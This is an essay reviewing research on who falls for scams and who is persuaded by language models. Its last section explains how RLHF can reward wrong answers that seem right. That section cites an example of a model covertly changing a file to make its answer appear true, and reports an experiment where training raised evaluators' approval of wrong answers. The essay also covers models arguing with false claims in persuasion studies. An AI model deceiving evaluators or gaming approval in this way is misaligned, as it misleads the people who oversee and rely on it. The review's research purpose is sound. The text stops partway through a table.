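*The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a review of fraud research, opens with the case of Charlotte Cowles, an American journalist who sometimes reports on financial matters. She took a call about suspicious activity on her Amazon account from someone who knew her date of birth and part of her social security number. A man claiming to work for the Federal Trade Commission then told her that someone using her name had committed serious crimes and that there were warrants for her arrest. A supposed CIA officer promised to protect her $80,000 in savings if she acted at once and spoke to no one. She withdrew $50,000 and handed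 it over.

Many scams follow a similar sequence. Scammers first select their targets, often with bought or stolen data. Hanoch and colleagues mention a hacker who sold information on 700 million LinkedIn users for $5,000. The scammers then pose as an official, a company or a friend to gain the target's trust. They use fear or the promise of a reward to get the target to act, and set a deadline that leaves little time to think. They also demand secrecy, so that nobody else has a chance to object. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) describes fake tax calls in which the caller tells people that they must pay immediately with gift cards, stay on the phone and tell nobody until they have paid.

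Some scams also rely on escalating commitment, in which each payment makes it harder to admit that the earlier ones were a mistake. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist Alessandra Teunisse describes the case of Arthur Stimpson, an English chartered surveyor with a university degree. In 2007 Stimpson received an email saying that he had won £2.7 million in the Spanish lottery. Over two years he paid £50,000 of his own money in "administrative costs" and persuaded at least thirteen people in his village to lend him more. He went to jail for fraud. His education didn't protect him, and his respectable position may have helped him convince his neighbors.

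Intelligence is most likely to help early in a scam, when the target can still ask why a tax agency would want gift cards. Later, there may be little left to reason about. Cowles could not check most of what the callers told her from her own knowledge, and they had forbidden her to hang up and ask someone else, which would have been the most useful check. Skill with numbers can even make a payment look sensible. Suppose Stimpson had thought there was only a 1 in 100 chance that the prize was real, and the next fee was £5,000. One percent of £2.7 million is £27,000, so paying would seem worthwhile, although the true chance was zero.

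### Why victim counts can mislead

Researchers often compare scam victims with everyone else, which doesn't separate how often scammers target people from how likely people are to give in each time. More educated people could be better at resisting scams and still become victims more often if scammers target them more.

Imagine two groups of 1,000 people, one more educated than the other. Scammers target the more educated group three times as often, perhaps because its members have more money, but each attempt is half as likely to succeed. For simplicity, nobody falls for more than one scam.

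| | Attempts | Success rate | Victims | Share of victims who report it | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 100 | 10% | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| More educated | 300 | 5% | 15 | 40% | 6 |

The more educated group accounts for 15 of the 25 victims, or 60%. If its victims are also twice as likely to report the crime, they file 75% of the reports. Someone who saw only the police reports would conclude that education makes people easier to deceive, although in this example it halves their risk per attempt.

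According to Statistics Canada, the share of people who have experienced fraud rises from 9% among those who didn't finish high school to 23% among those with graduate studies. The more educated group may be just as likely to fall for each attempt but face about two and a half times as many, or they may be half as likely to fall for each attempt but face about five times as many. These figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

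Koning and colleagues' Dutch survey, reported in *Risk factors for fraud victimization*, asked separately about exposure to fraud attempts, susceptibility to them and actual victimization. Hanoch and colleagues report that in this survey a higher level of education predicted more exposure to investment fraud, prize fraud, phishing and several other types. Some surveys find a similar pattern for income. British households with an income of £50,000 were almost twice as likely to report fraud as those with less than £10,000.

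Only about 14% of victims of personal financial fraud in the United States in 2017 told the police, according to the Office of Justice Programs. Surveys find some of the others, but only those who realize they were cheated and are willing to admit it. Such underreporting can change a study's conclusions. Older adults often report less fraud than younger ones in surveys, yet the National Institute of Justice describes four mail scams whose customer databases showed that older victims were hit more often and lost more money. Databases like these avoid the reporting problem, but they contain no information about the victims' intelligence.

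Experiments that send everyone the same offer remove differences in exposure. Hanoch and colleagues cite two in which more educated people were less inclined to respond to mass-marketing scams, though in one of them numeracy made no difference. In another experiment, with older adults, education was unrelated to vulnerability to a government impersonation scam. Education may help more when people have time to doubt an offer, as they do with a prize letter but less so with a caller who claims to be from the government and wants an immediate answer. With so few experiments, this is a guess.

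### Prizes, threats and purchases

Studying only people whom scammers have approached also reduces the exposure problem. In *Does One Size Fit All?*, a brief from the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, DeLiema, Li and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,375 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization. Roughly 650 had ignored the scammer. Of the 719 who responded, 307 lost money. The links with education and financial literacy (knowledge of matters such as inflation and investing) varied by type of scam.

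| Type of scam | College education | High financial literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity (fake investments, prizes or jobs) | More likely to lose money | Less likely to lose money |
| Threat (fake tax demands, tech support or arrests) | No link found | Conflicting accounts |
| Purchase (goods that don't exist or aren't as described) | No link found | No link found |
| Phishing (messages impersonating a trusted sender) | Less likely to respond | No link found |

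Both of the "conflicting accounts" are in the brief. Financial literacy protects against threat scams according to its results section but not according to its discussion, which suggests that knowing about investments doesn't help against fear. Only six people had lost money to phishing, too few to analyze, so the last row covers replying to phishing rather than losing money to it.

College-educated people and higher earners were more likely to lose money to scams that require money to invest. So were people who could not have raised $2,000 in an emergency, so temptation may matter as much as wealth. In threat scams, people who rated themselves as good at handling everyday finances were more likely to lose money, which suggests that feeling competent does not give the protection that actual competence would.

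People were also more likely to lose money if the scammer seemed official to them, or if they had nobody to discuss the offer with or chose not to. Having heard of the particular scam before reduced vulnerability by as much as 86%. Someone who recognizes a scam doesn't have to work out what is wrong with it, so this protection requires very little intelligence.

The sample leaves out anyone who never noticed the scam or never reported it. It can show how people who lost money differ from others who complained, but it may not represent the people scammers deceived most thoroughly.

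### Old age and cognitive decline

Most evidence linking cognitive ability to fraud susceptibility comes from studies of older people. *Childhood Socioeconomic Status Interacts with Cognitive Function to Impact Scam Susceptibility* (Glover, Yu and colleagues) studied 1,071 people without dementia, with an average age of 81, in Chicago's long-running Rush Memory and Aging Project. Participants took 19 tests of memory, speed and other abilities. Those with higher scores tended to be less susceptible to scams (a correlation of −0.26), and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education.

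But they measured susceptibility with a five-item questionnaire, not a record of losses. One item asked whether people felt they had to answer the phone even if they didn't know who was calling. Another asked whether they agreed that an offer that sounds too good to be true usually is. More able participants may behave more cautiously, or they may just be better at recognizing the cautious answer.

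Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, compared 51 victims of actual fraud with 100 non-victims, all from Southern Ontario and over 60. The non-victims scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on cognitive ability, so a random non-victim would outscore a random victim about 68% of the time. The measure of ability is weak because participants rated themselves, for instance on whether they have to hunt for words when they speak. Someone who has lost money to a scam may well think less of their own mind afterward.

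The paper also exaggerates its result. It says that a 10-point drop in the ability score makes a person about 11 times more likely to be a victim. But it estimates that each extra point multiplies the odds of being a victim by 0.93, so a 10-point drop roughly doubles the odds (1/0.93^10 ≈ 2.07).

Even with better measures, studies of old age would only partly show whether intelligence protects people, because an 80-year-old with a low score may have had average ability all their life or may once have been brilliant and declined. *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* finds that both decreasing cognition and overconfidence in one's financial knowledge predict victimization. The two may be connected. Gamble, Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *Aging, Financial Literacy, and Fraud*, found that financial literacy fell as cognition did, and Hanoch and colleagues add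 that people were unaware of the loss. A retired accountant, for example, might go on trusting their judgment after it has become unreliable. These findings are a good reason to protect older people, but they don't show that a bright 40-year-old is safer than an average one.

### Investment fraud in two national registers

Data from Finland and Sweden come closer to answering that question, because young men there took ability tests when they entered or enlisted for military service, and researchers can link their scores to later financial records.

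*Household Responses to Phantom Riches* (Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues, 2023) examines Wincapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with money from later ones. From 2003 to 2008, it claimed to earn several hundred percent in six months, first from sports betting and then from currency trading, but it never made a trade. The police interviewed 3,093 of its investors, including Finland's former chief of defense, university professors and professional investment advisers.

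Participation in the scam was most common among people of average ability and education, even after the researchers controlled for income. Knüpfer and colleagues suggest that more able people are better at spotting a scam, while less able people take fewer financial risks. The result has the same shape as the curve in McGuire's model of persuasion, but the reasons may be different. People could join only if a member invited them, so some may have stayed out because they didn't know any members.

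The comparison between the investors and the average Finn is less clear. The paper's introduction says that the investors had higher cognitive ability than the population, but its data section says only that their scores were not significantly lower. Comparing them with people who held ordinary stocks and funds is more informative, since both groups had money and were willing to invest it. The ordinary investors scored 0.28 standard deviations higher, which is a small advantage. If one person were picked at random from each group, the ordinary investor would have the higher score about 58% of the time.

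The Swedish results show much clearer protection. *Cognitive ability and financial fraud victimization* (Malisa, Hagen and Nystedt, 2025) examines savers in the public pension system, which had expelled several fund companies for misconduct, with some cases ending in prison sentences. People with higher test scores were less likely to have chosen one of the fraudulent companies, and the relationship was strong and nearly linear. Verbal skill mattered most. The researchers also checked that the result didn't just reflect a general tendency for less able people to end up in worse funds.

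The difference between the countries may come from who could take part. To join Wincapita, a person needed spare cash, an appetite for risk and a friend who was already a member. Swedish pension savers already had money in the system and only had to pick a fund, so differences in wealth and invitations were less likely to obscure the effect of ability. The Swedish study is probably the better guide to how well intelligence protects people once they face the choice, although the fund companies may still have targeted some savers more than others.

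#### Victims who knew about investing

Researchers disagree about whether financial knowledge protects investors. *Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries* (Bar Lev, Maha and Topliceanu, 2022) cites one study in which almost 75% of the victims interviewed had little knowledge of investing, and another in which victims of investment fraud were more financially literate than the general population. People who know about investing are more likely to be looking for investments, so greater exposure to fraud could explain part of the conflict. Their knowledge may also make them less cautious.

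Hanoch and colleagues describe two analyses of the same Chinese household survey that measured different outcomes and got different results. One found that financially literate people were better at detecting fraud. The other found that people with low or high financial literacy were more likely to have been victims than those in between. Both findings can be true if scammers approach knowledgeable people more often, or if knowledge helps people recognize common scams but also leads them to take more risks.

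Some victims reason quite carefully. Bar Lev and colleagues describe interviews with 31 victims of investment fraud, who had looked for information and consulted experts, relatives or friends before investing. Their checks were inconclusive or even seemed to confirm that the investment was genuine. Some felt safe because the money went to an account at an old, established bank. Others distrusted banks and governments, and later blamed the authorities for ruining what they still thought was a profitable business. More intelligence would have helped these people only if it had led them to better evidence, because checking can't expose a fraud if the fraudster controls what the victim finds.

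### Phishing

In phishing, a message impersonates a trusted sender to obtain a password, a card number or some other advantage. Tjostheim's *Phishing, Data-Disclosure and The Cognitive Reflection Test* reports three national surveys in Norway, with 1,148, 1,405 and 1,290 participants. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were less likely to report being victims. Each additional correct answer multiplied the odds of being a victim by 0.68 in the first survey and 0.75 in the other two. At 0.75, if 20% of people with no correct answers were victims, about 10% of otherwise similar people with three correct answers would be. Education made no difference in two of the surveys, and in the third more educated people were slightly more likely to be victims.

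*Exploring Data-Disclosure Vulnerabilities and Phishing Assessed by the Cognitive Reflection Test*, a follow-up based on five surveys, again found that CRT scores predicted who became a victim. But the three original surveys had no direct question about phishing, because many people don't know the word. Participants instead reported whether anyone had misused their payment card or stolen their identity in the past year. A thief can get card details from a hacked shop without deceiving the cardholder, so the surveys may measure careful habits online as much as resistance to deception. In line with this, people who agreed to share their personal data with the researchers were more likely to be victims.

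Smaller experiments show the effect of reflection more directly. In a study of 121 students that Tjostheim describes, those with higher CRT scores rated links as less safe in both ordinary phishing emails (a correlation of −0.30) and ones tailored to the recipient (−0.23). CRT scores had almost no correlation with ratings of genuine emails (−0.01), so the higher scorers seem to have recognized phishing rather than distrusted every email. Another experiment asked 100 university students and staff to assess QR codes. Reflective people were less likely to follow the fake ones, but only if they didn't know what the experiment was about. Being warned seems to have made everyone check the codes, whether or not they were usually reflective.

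Skill at spotting cues that an email is fake can also make up for a lack of reflection. Wiggins, Bayl-Smith and Morrison had 145 people sort phishing emails from genuine ones, and those who were low in both reflection and the use of cues did significantly worse than everyone else.

#### What happens in real inboxes

Participants in a laboratory expect to judge emails, but in field experiments researchers send fake phishing messages to people who don't know they are being tested. Sommestad and Karlzén's *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* pooled 48 papers and found that an average of 21% of recipients followed the message's instructions, with a margin of error from 19% to 24%.

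Of the 140 statistical tests in these papers, 116 concerned the recipients' characteristics, such as personality, age, education and experience with computers. Most results were insignificant or mixed, and few traits mattered consistently. None of the traits was an intelligence test score, so the field experiments provide almost no direct evidence about intelligence. Sommestad and Karlzén mention a laboratory study in which intelligence correlated at 0.27 with the ability to detect phishing.

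The choice of scam had a much clearer effect. When researchers tried different stories on the same population, 5.9 times as many people fell for the more successful one. That figure is somewhat inflated because Sommestad and Karlzén decided which story counted as more successful after seeing the results, but some differences were very large. In one experiment, 0.3% of recipients fell for an email about a credit card and 37% for one about course registration. In another, 72% responded when the message seemed to come from someone they knew, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger.

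Timing also matters. An email about a missed call was more convincing to people who had missed one. A very intelligent person expecting a message about course registration has little reason to examine it closely, while a less intelligent person who isn't taking any courses will delete it. Scammers can find out what people are expecting even when they can't measure how intelligent those people are.

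Hanoch and colleagues report that scammers already use AI to write more realistic messages in any language they choose. Good grammar removes one of the clues that careful readers rely on, and scammers can use a language model to adapt each message to its recipient with little effort. In the experiments that Sommestad and Karlzén pooled, adapting the email to its recipients made it about 1.5 times as successful. They collected those experiments in 2019, before modern language models existed, and the emails probably had more visible flaws than a scammer's best messages do now. Reflective people may therefore have a smaller advantage than the older studies suggest. They could keep most of it if they habitually contact the supposed sender separately instead of looking for spelling mistakes.

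### Gullibility and social intelligence

Judging an argument is a different task from deciding whether to trust the person making it. Teunisse and her colleagues define gullibility as accepting a false premise despite signs that its source is untrustworthy. They measured it using a questionnaire with statements such as "If anyone is likely to fall for a scam, it's me."

More gullible people had lower social intelligence: they were worse at reading social cues and working out other people's motives and intentions. But they did not have lower general intelligence, and they were no more trusting than others. In a further study, Americans with higher gullibility scores found scam emails much more persuasive and said they would be more likely to reply.

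This suggests that people can avoid a scam without finding a flaw in the story. Cowles might not have been able to prove that the warrants were fake, but she could have wondered why a real officer would forbid her to tell anyone. A person who is good at logic puzzles may not think to ask about motives.

The finding relies on self-ratings, which are a weak measure because people judge their own gullibility partly by their past experience, and that depends on how often scammers have targeted them and how convincing the scams were. A clever person who has lost money to a convincing scam may score as more gullible than a careless person scammers have left alone. The lack of a link with general intelligence also conflicts with the Swedish pension data, where ability clearly predicted people's choices. General ability may have helped there because people choosing a fund have time to read and compare.

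General suspicion doesn't seem to help much. Judges and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between victims and non-victims. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey of 3,087 American adults for *Exposed to Scams*, 25% of those who most strongly believed that the world is unfair had lost money to a scam in the past year, compared with 17% of those who believed it least. However, losing money to a scam could also lead people to see the world as unfair.

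## Who is persuaded by language models

A language model can immediately answer questions on almost any subject, including unexpected ones that can trip up a scammer working from a script. It can also add several facts that the listener has no time to check. In experiments with tens of thousands of participants, researchers have measured how much conversations with language models change people's minds. They have learned much less about which people change their minds, and very little about whether intelligence makes a difference.

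### How models persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one side of a political issue drawn from a set of 707. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Under average conditions, they moved 9.4 points further toward the model's side than people who had no such conversation. With GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

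Each model received one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or supply facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Across the eight instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

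Language models also persuaded voters less in election experiments when they were instructed to avoid facts and evidence. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, compared voters who talked with a model supporting one candidate to voters whose model supported the rival. In Canada, after adjustment for their earlier preferences, the two groups ended up 10.0 points apart on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, compared with 4.2 points when the models had that instruction. In Poland, the gap shrank from 9.9 points to 2.2.

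Persuasiveness also depends on post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Hackenburg's team used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This resembles RLHF, but it selects for changes of opinion instead of good ratings. It made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive, and it made a small one as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Size mattered less. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart.

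The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages for the whole study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

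The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps models that try to pack in more facts run out of true ones. Whatever the cause, a listener can't detect a wrong figure about hospital waiting times by reasoning alone.

### Against debaters, canvassers and campaign advertisements

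*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against skilled people. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

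| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models also persuaded people to give more real money than human canvassers did. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity.

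Most of AI's lead seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the AI's lead over debaters who had since practiced against it fell to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. With 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, a listener has about 23 seconds per claim, including time to read and reply, which is too little for even a brilliant person to verify unfamiliar facts.

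Participants didn't notice which models were unreliable, either. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In AI debate, an opposing model could point out some of these errors, but nobody did so here.

Five to ten months later, though, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

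*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. The first, with 12,988 participants, compared conversations with language models to campaign videos. A conversation raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the effects were 13.6 points for a conversation and 5.9 for a video, though the video figure came from an earlier experiment because of a technical fault. People spend longer on a conversation than on a short video, so the comparison is better evidence of what campaigns could achieve with chatbots than of how well the models argue.

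In the same study, instructing models to supply facts made no difference to their persuasiveness on average, and it made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive (12.7 points instead of 17.1). This complicates the account of why models persuade, since adding claims may make some models more persuasive and others less.

None of these political results shows that anyone was misled. Most of the claims were accurate, and a person who supports a higher minimum wage after hearing several good reasons for it may have judged well. To find out whether people resist bad arguments, researchers need questions with correct answers.

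### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that used 30 such questions. Each question had two possible answers and concerned physics, logic, probability or general knowledge. One asked which way a helium balloon moves when the car it is in accelerates (forward). Participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence, then had short conversations with an adviser about five of them. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, true or false, and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might sometimes be wrong.

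Over the first four conversations, the model built a track record of being right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

The 123 undergraduates in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 students in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the model was right about it roughly half the time. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Its last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model had the much harder task of talking them out of something they knew. The table shows how many people switched to the model's answer.

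| Experiment | Feedback | Average confidence before the last conversation | Switched, if the model had always been right | Switched, if the model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, being wrong four times in a row did not make the model less persuasive. The 89% in Experiment 2 is less alarming than it looks, because people who are nearly guessing often change their answer anyway. The researchers put that background rate at about 40% in Experiment 1, which chose its last questions in the same way. The rate was under 3% in Experiment 3, so the 48% is more worrying, but it comes from only about 50 people, and the true share could plausibly be between 34% and 62%. The 10-point difference between the two groups without feedback could also be chance.

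Feedback helped a great deal, but not always enough. Participants in Experiment 1 who had watched the model fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still took its advice. They also couldn't tell why it was failing, and thought it about equally likely that it was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

The model's explanations accounted for much of its persuasive effect. Other students in Experiment 3 saw a single line in which the assistant named an answer without giving reasons. Of these, 17% switched answers, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with it.

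In Experiment 4, adults recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. They agreed with the adviser's position after 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of conversations with a human. GPT-5's advantage appeared at the first disagreement, before either adviser had a track record, so people seem to trust AI advice from the start and to lose that trust only when they see it fail.

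Some features of the design probably made people easier to persuade. Participants earned no money for correct answers, and few people have strong views on topics like helium balloons. The questions were also deliberately counterintuitive, and average accuracy before any conversation was 49% in the first two experiments, about chance level.

### When the truth has an advantage

If listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones, a model should win more often when it is right. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and the participant could not tell from its record whether it was right this time. The model won 81% of these conversations when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

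In the last conversations of Experiment 4, people switched to a human adviser's answer 65% of the time when it was true and 33% when it was false, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. They switched to GPT-5's answer 78% of the time when it was true and 63% when it was false, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. A lower d′ would be expected against a more skillful persuader, but the difference between the two advisers was small enough to be due to chance.

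Almost all of the truth's advantage came from people who were confident in their original answer. In the researchers' statistical model, the advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident.

| Original answer | Persuaded, at 50% confidence | Persuaded, at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82% | 60% |
| Incorrect | 83% | 77% |

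Confidence helped people hold on to correct answers without making them much more stubborn about wrong ones, probably because people who are confidently right often know why and can use that reason to test what the model says. But feeling confident is a poor sign that one is safe from being misled, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to consult chatbots about things they are unsure of, and when participants were unsure, true claims were no more persuasive than false ones.

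The model was more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong only if people could converse with it. Among students in Experiment 3 who got no feedback, it won 81% of its early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With one-line hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Conversation gave people a chance to find contradictions, and sometimes the model conceded. One question, which closely resembles an item on the CRT, asked when a jar is half full if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10. The answer is day 9, but "day 5" is tempting. Models that had to defend day 5 conceded 54% of the time.

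This protection depends on the model's behavior and may not last. When the researchers left out conversations in which the model conceded, the truth's overall advantage fell from 10 points to 8 and was no longer statistically significant. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the two questions that produced the most concessions before testing it, but on the remaining questions, the older GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a false answer.

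In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello and colleagues had models argue either for or against conspiracy theories. Whether a conversation moved people toward the truth depended heavily on which side the model was instructed to argue. On average, the models were about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. However, debunking was more likely to produce very large changes of mind, and it had roughly three times as much effect on what people were willing to post online. The increases in belief were also reversible.

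On Jones's questions, people also benefited from advice mainly when the adviser was usually right. In the first four conversations of Experiment 4, advisers argued for the correct answer about three-quarters of the time, and participants' accuracy rose from 50% to 69%. In the last conversation of Experiment 1, where the model was right about half the time, accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

### Opposite findings on need for cognition

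After their conversations, students in the first three experiments filled in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Need for cognition was the trait most clearly linked to the results. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt the model's answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting the model meant working through fluent, detailed arguments, which people who dislike effortful thinking may not bother to do.

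This evidence is modest. The analysis was exploratory, and the 3.9-point effect narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing ten traits (p = 0.054), though a similar effect on changes in confidence remained significant. The researchers adjusted for whether the model was right, but they estimated a single effect for true and false advice together. Students who enjoy thinking may therefore have been harder to persuade whether the advice was true or false, which would be response bias rather than discernment.

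Need for cognition also has a small effect compared with the situation. In Experiment 3, feedback cut the share of students who believed an always-wrong model from 48% to 21%. Two students would have to be nearly seven standard deviations apart in need for cognition to have an expected difference of 27 points, and no real pair is likely to be that far apart.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, found a link in the opposite direction. In their Talk2AI project, 770 people each had four conversations with one of four models about topics such as climate change, misinformation on social media and anxiety about mathematics. People with a higher need for cognition reported larger changes of opinion. So did people who trusted language models more, or who were more agreeable or extraverted.

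The two studies may conflict only because they measured different things. Jones and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a conversation, while the Talk2AI result is based on how much people thought they had changed. Someone who likes examining their own views may notice a small shift that others miss, or be more willing to admit it. In support of this, participants' conviction in their original positions stayed fairly stable over the four conversations, even though some reported a change of opinion.

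The arguments may also have differed in quality, and Petty and Cacioppo would expect careful thinkers to respond to that. Many of the arguments in Jones's experiments were for false answers, including every one in the last round of Experiment 3. On social issues, the models could often have given good reasons. If so, the same habit of careful thought would make people resistant to persuasion in one study and open to it in the other, and both could be signs of good judgment.

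That explanation is attractive but untested. The Talk2AI topics had no answer key, so there was no way to check whether people moved in the right direction, and the models' arguments weren't reliably sound. Carrillo and colleagues found fallacious reasoning in about one conversational turn in six, from humans and models alike. Enjoying the discussion might have made some people pay more attention to bad arguments as well as good ones. Earlier research found that need for cognition had little or no effect on persuasion, so it wouldn't be surprising if the direction of the effect varied with the topic.

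The word "only" in the title of the Talk2AI paper is too strong. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of 49 overlapping subgroups of listeners. A small group of unusually susceptible people could not produce that pattern.

### Education, knowledge and trust in AI

Jones and colleagues also asked participants how much they knew about physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves higher in a subject were more accurate and more confident on its questions before the conversations, but they were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced," so the study barely tested real expertise. A student who has taken one physics course may still not know the answer to a particular physics question. People who were confident in a specific correct answer were harder to persuade, which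 suggests that protection comes from knowing the particular fact or principle at issue.

Hackenburg's study of expert persuaders examined 14 characteristics of the listener, and only initial attitude and knowledge of the issue clearly made a difference. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. The smaller lead could mean either that more knowledgeable people resisted AI more or that human persuaders were better at convincing them.

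Lin and colleagues searched their Canadian and Polish data for the kinds of voters that the models moved most, using about twenty characteristics that included education, income, political interest and everyday use of AI. In Canada the most important was trust in AI, with more trusting people moving further. In Poland it was age, with older people moving less. The researchers ran this search after seeing the results, and the top characteristic differed between the two countries, so the search can suggest hypotheses but is weak evidence for them. It at least makes sense that trust in AI would affect how far people move, since it also appears in the Talk2AI results and a listener who can't check 37 claims has to decide whether to trust their source.

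None of these findings comes from an intelligence test or the CRT. Need for cognition, trust in AI and expertise in Jones's study are all self-reports. Education is a poor measure of ability, as the research on headlines showed, and knowledge of one political issue is narrower still. Researchers could fill this gap by adding an ability test to the start of Jones's experiments, having the model defend the correct answer half the time, and comparing d′ for high and low scorers. Ability would probably help most on questions like the sourdough one, where a listener can work out the answer without trusting anyone, and much less when the argument rests on figures that only the model supplied.

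## Whether experts detect misleading answers trained to win approval

Most people in those persuasion experiments had no special knowledge of the questions, and the students in Jones and colleagues' study who said they knew a subject well were no harder to persuade. Professionals who review AI output should do better because they know the field, can often run the program or look up the drug, and are paid to find mistakes. But developers may have trained the model to win the approval of similar reviewers.

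### Why training can favor answers that only seem right

In RLHF, the reward model is the one that learns to predict people's ratings. Suppose the model in training is right a share p of the time, and evaluators approve a share h of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones. Then

approval = p × h + (1 − p) × f

The model can gain approval by being right more often (a higher p) or by making its wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators approve more of them (a higher f). Raising p by 10 percentage points adds 10 × (h − f) points of approval, and raising f by 10 points adds 10 × (1 − p). The table shows both gains for a model that is right half the time.

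| Evaluator | h | f | Gain from being right more often | Gain from more convincing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 95% | 5% | 9 points | 5 points |
| In a hurry | 60% | 40% | 2 points | 5 points |
| Cannot check | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 5 points |

Training strengthens whatever earns a higher score, so deception can arise without anyone intending it. The forum post *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives the example of a model that answers a question the way the user hoped and also changes a file, unseen, to make the answer appear true. An evaluator who sees only the answer and the altered file will reward the model.

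The argument shows what the training rewards, but not what a real model will learn. A trick that earns a high score from a reward model may look absurd to a person.

### Teachers, writers and programmers as evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested this with human evaluators on two tasks. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork as evaluators. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

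In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a hard puzzle. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to judge whether the program worked. They could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general ratings of chatbots and the other on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

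| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, before | All judgments that were mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
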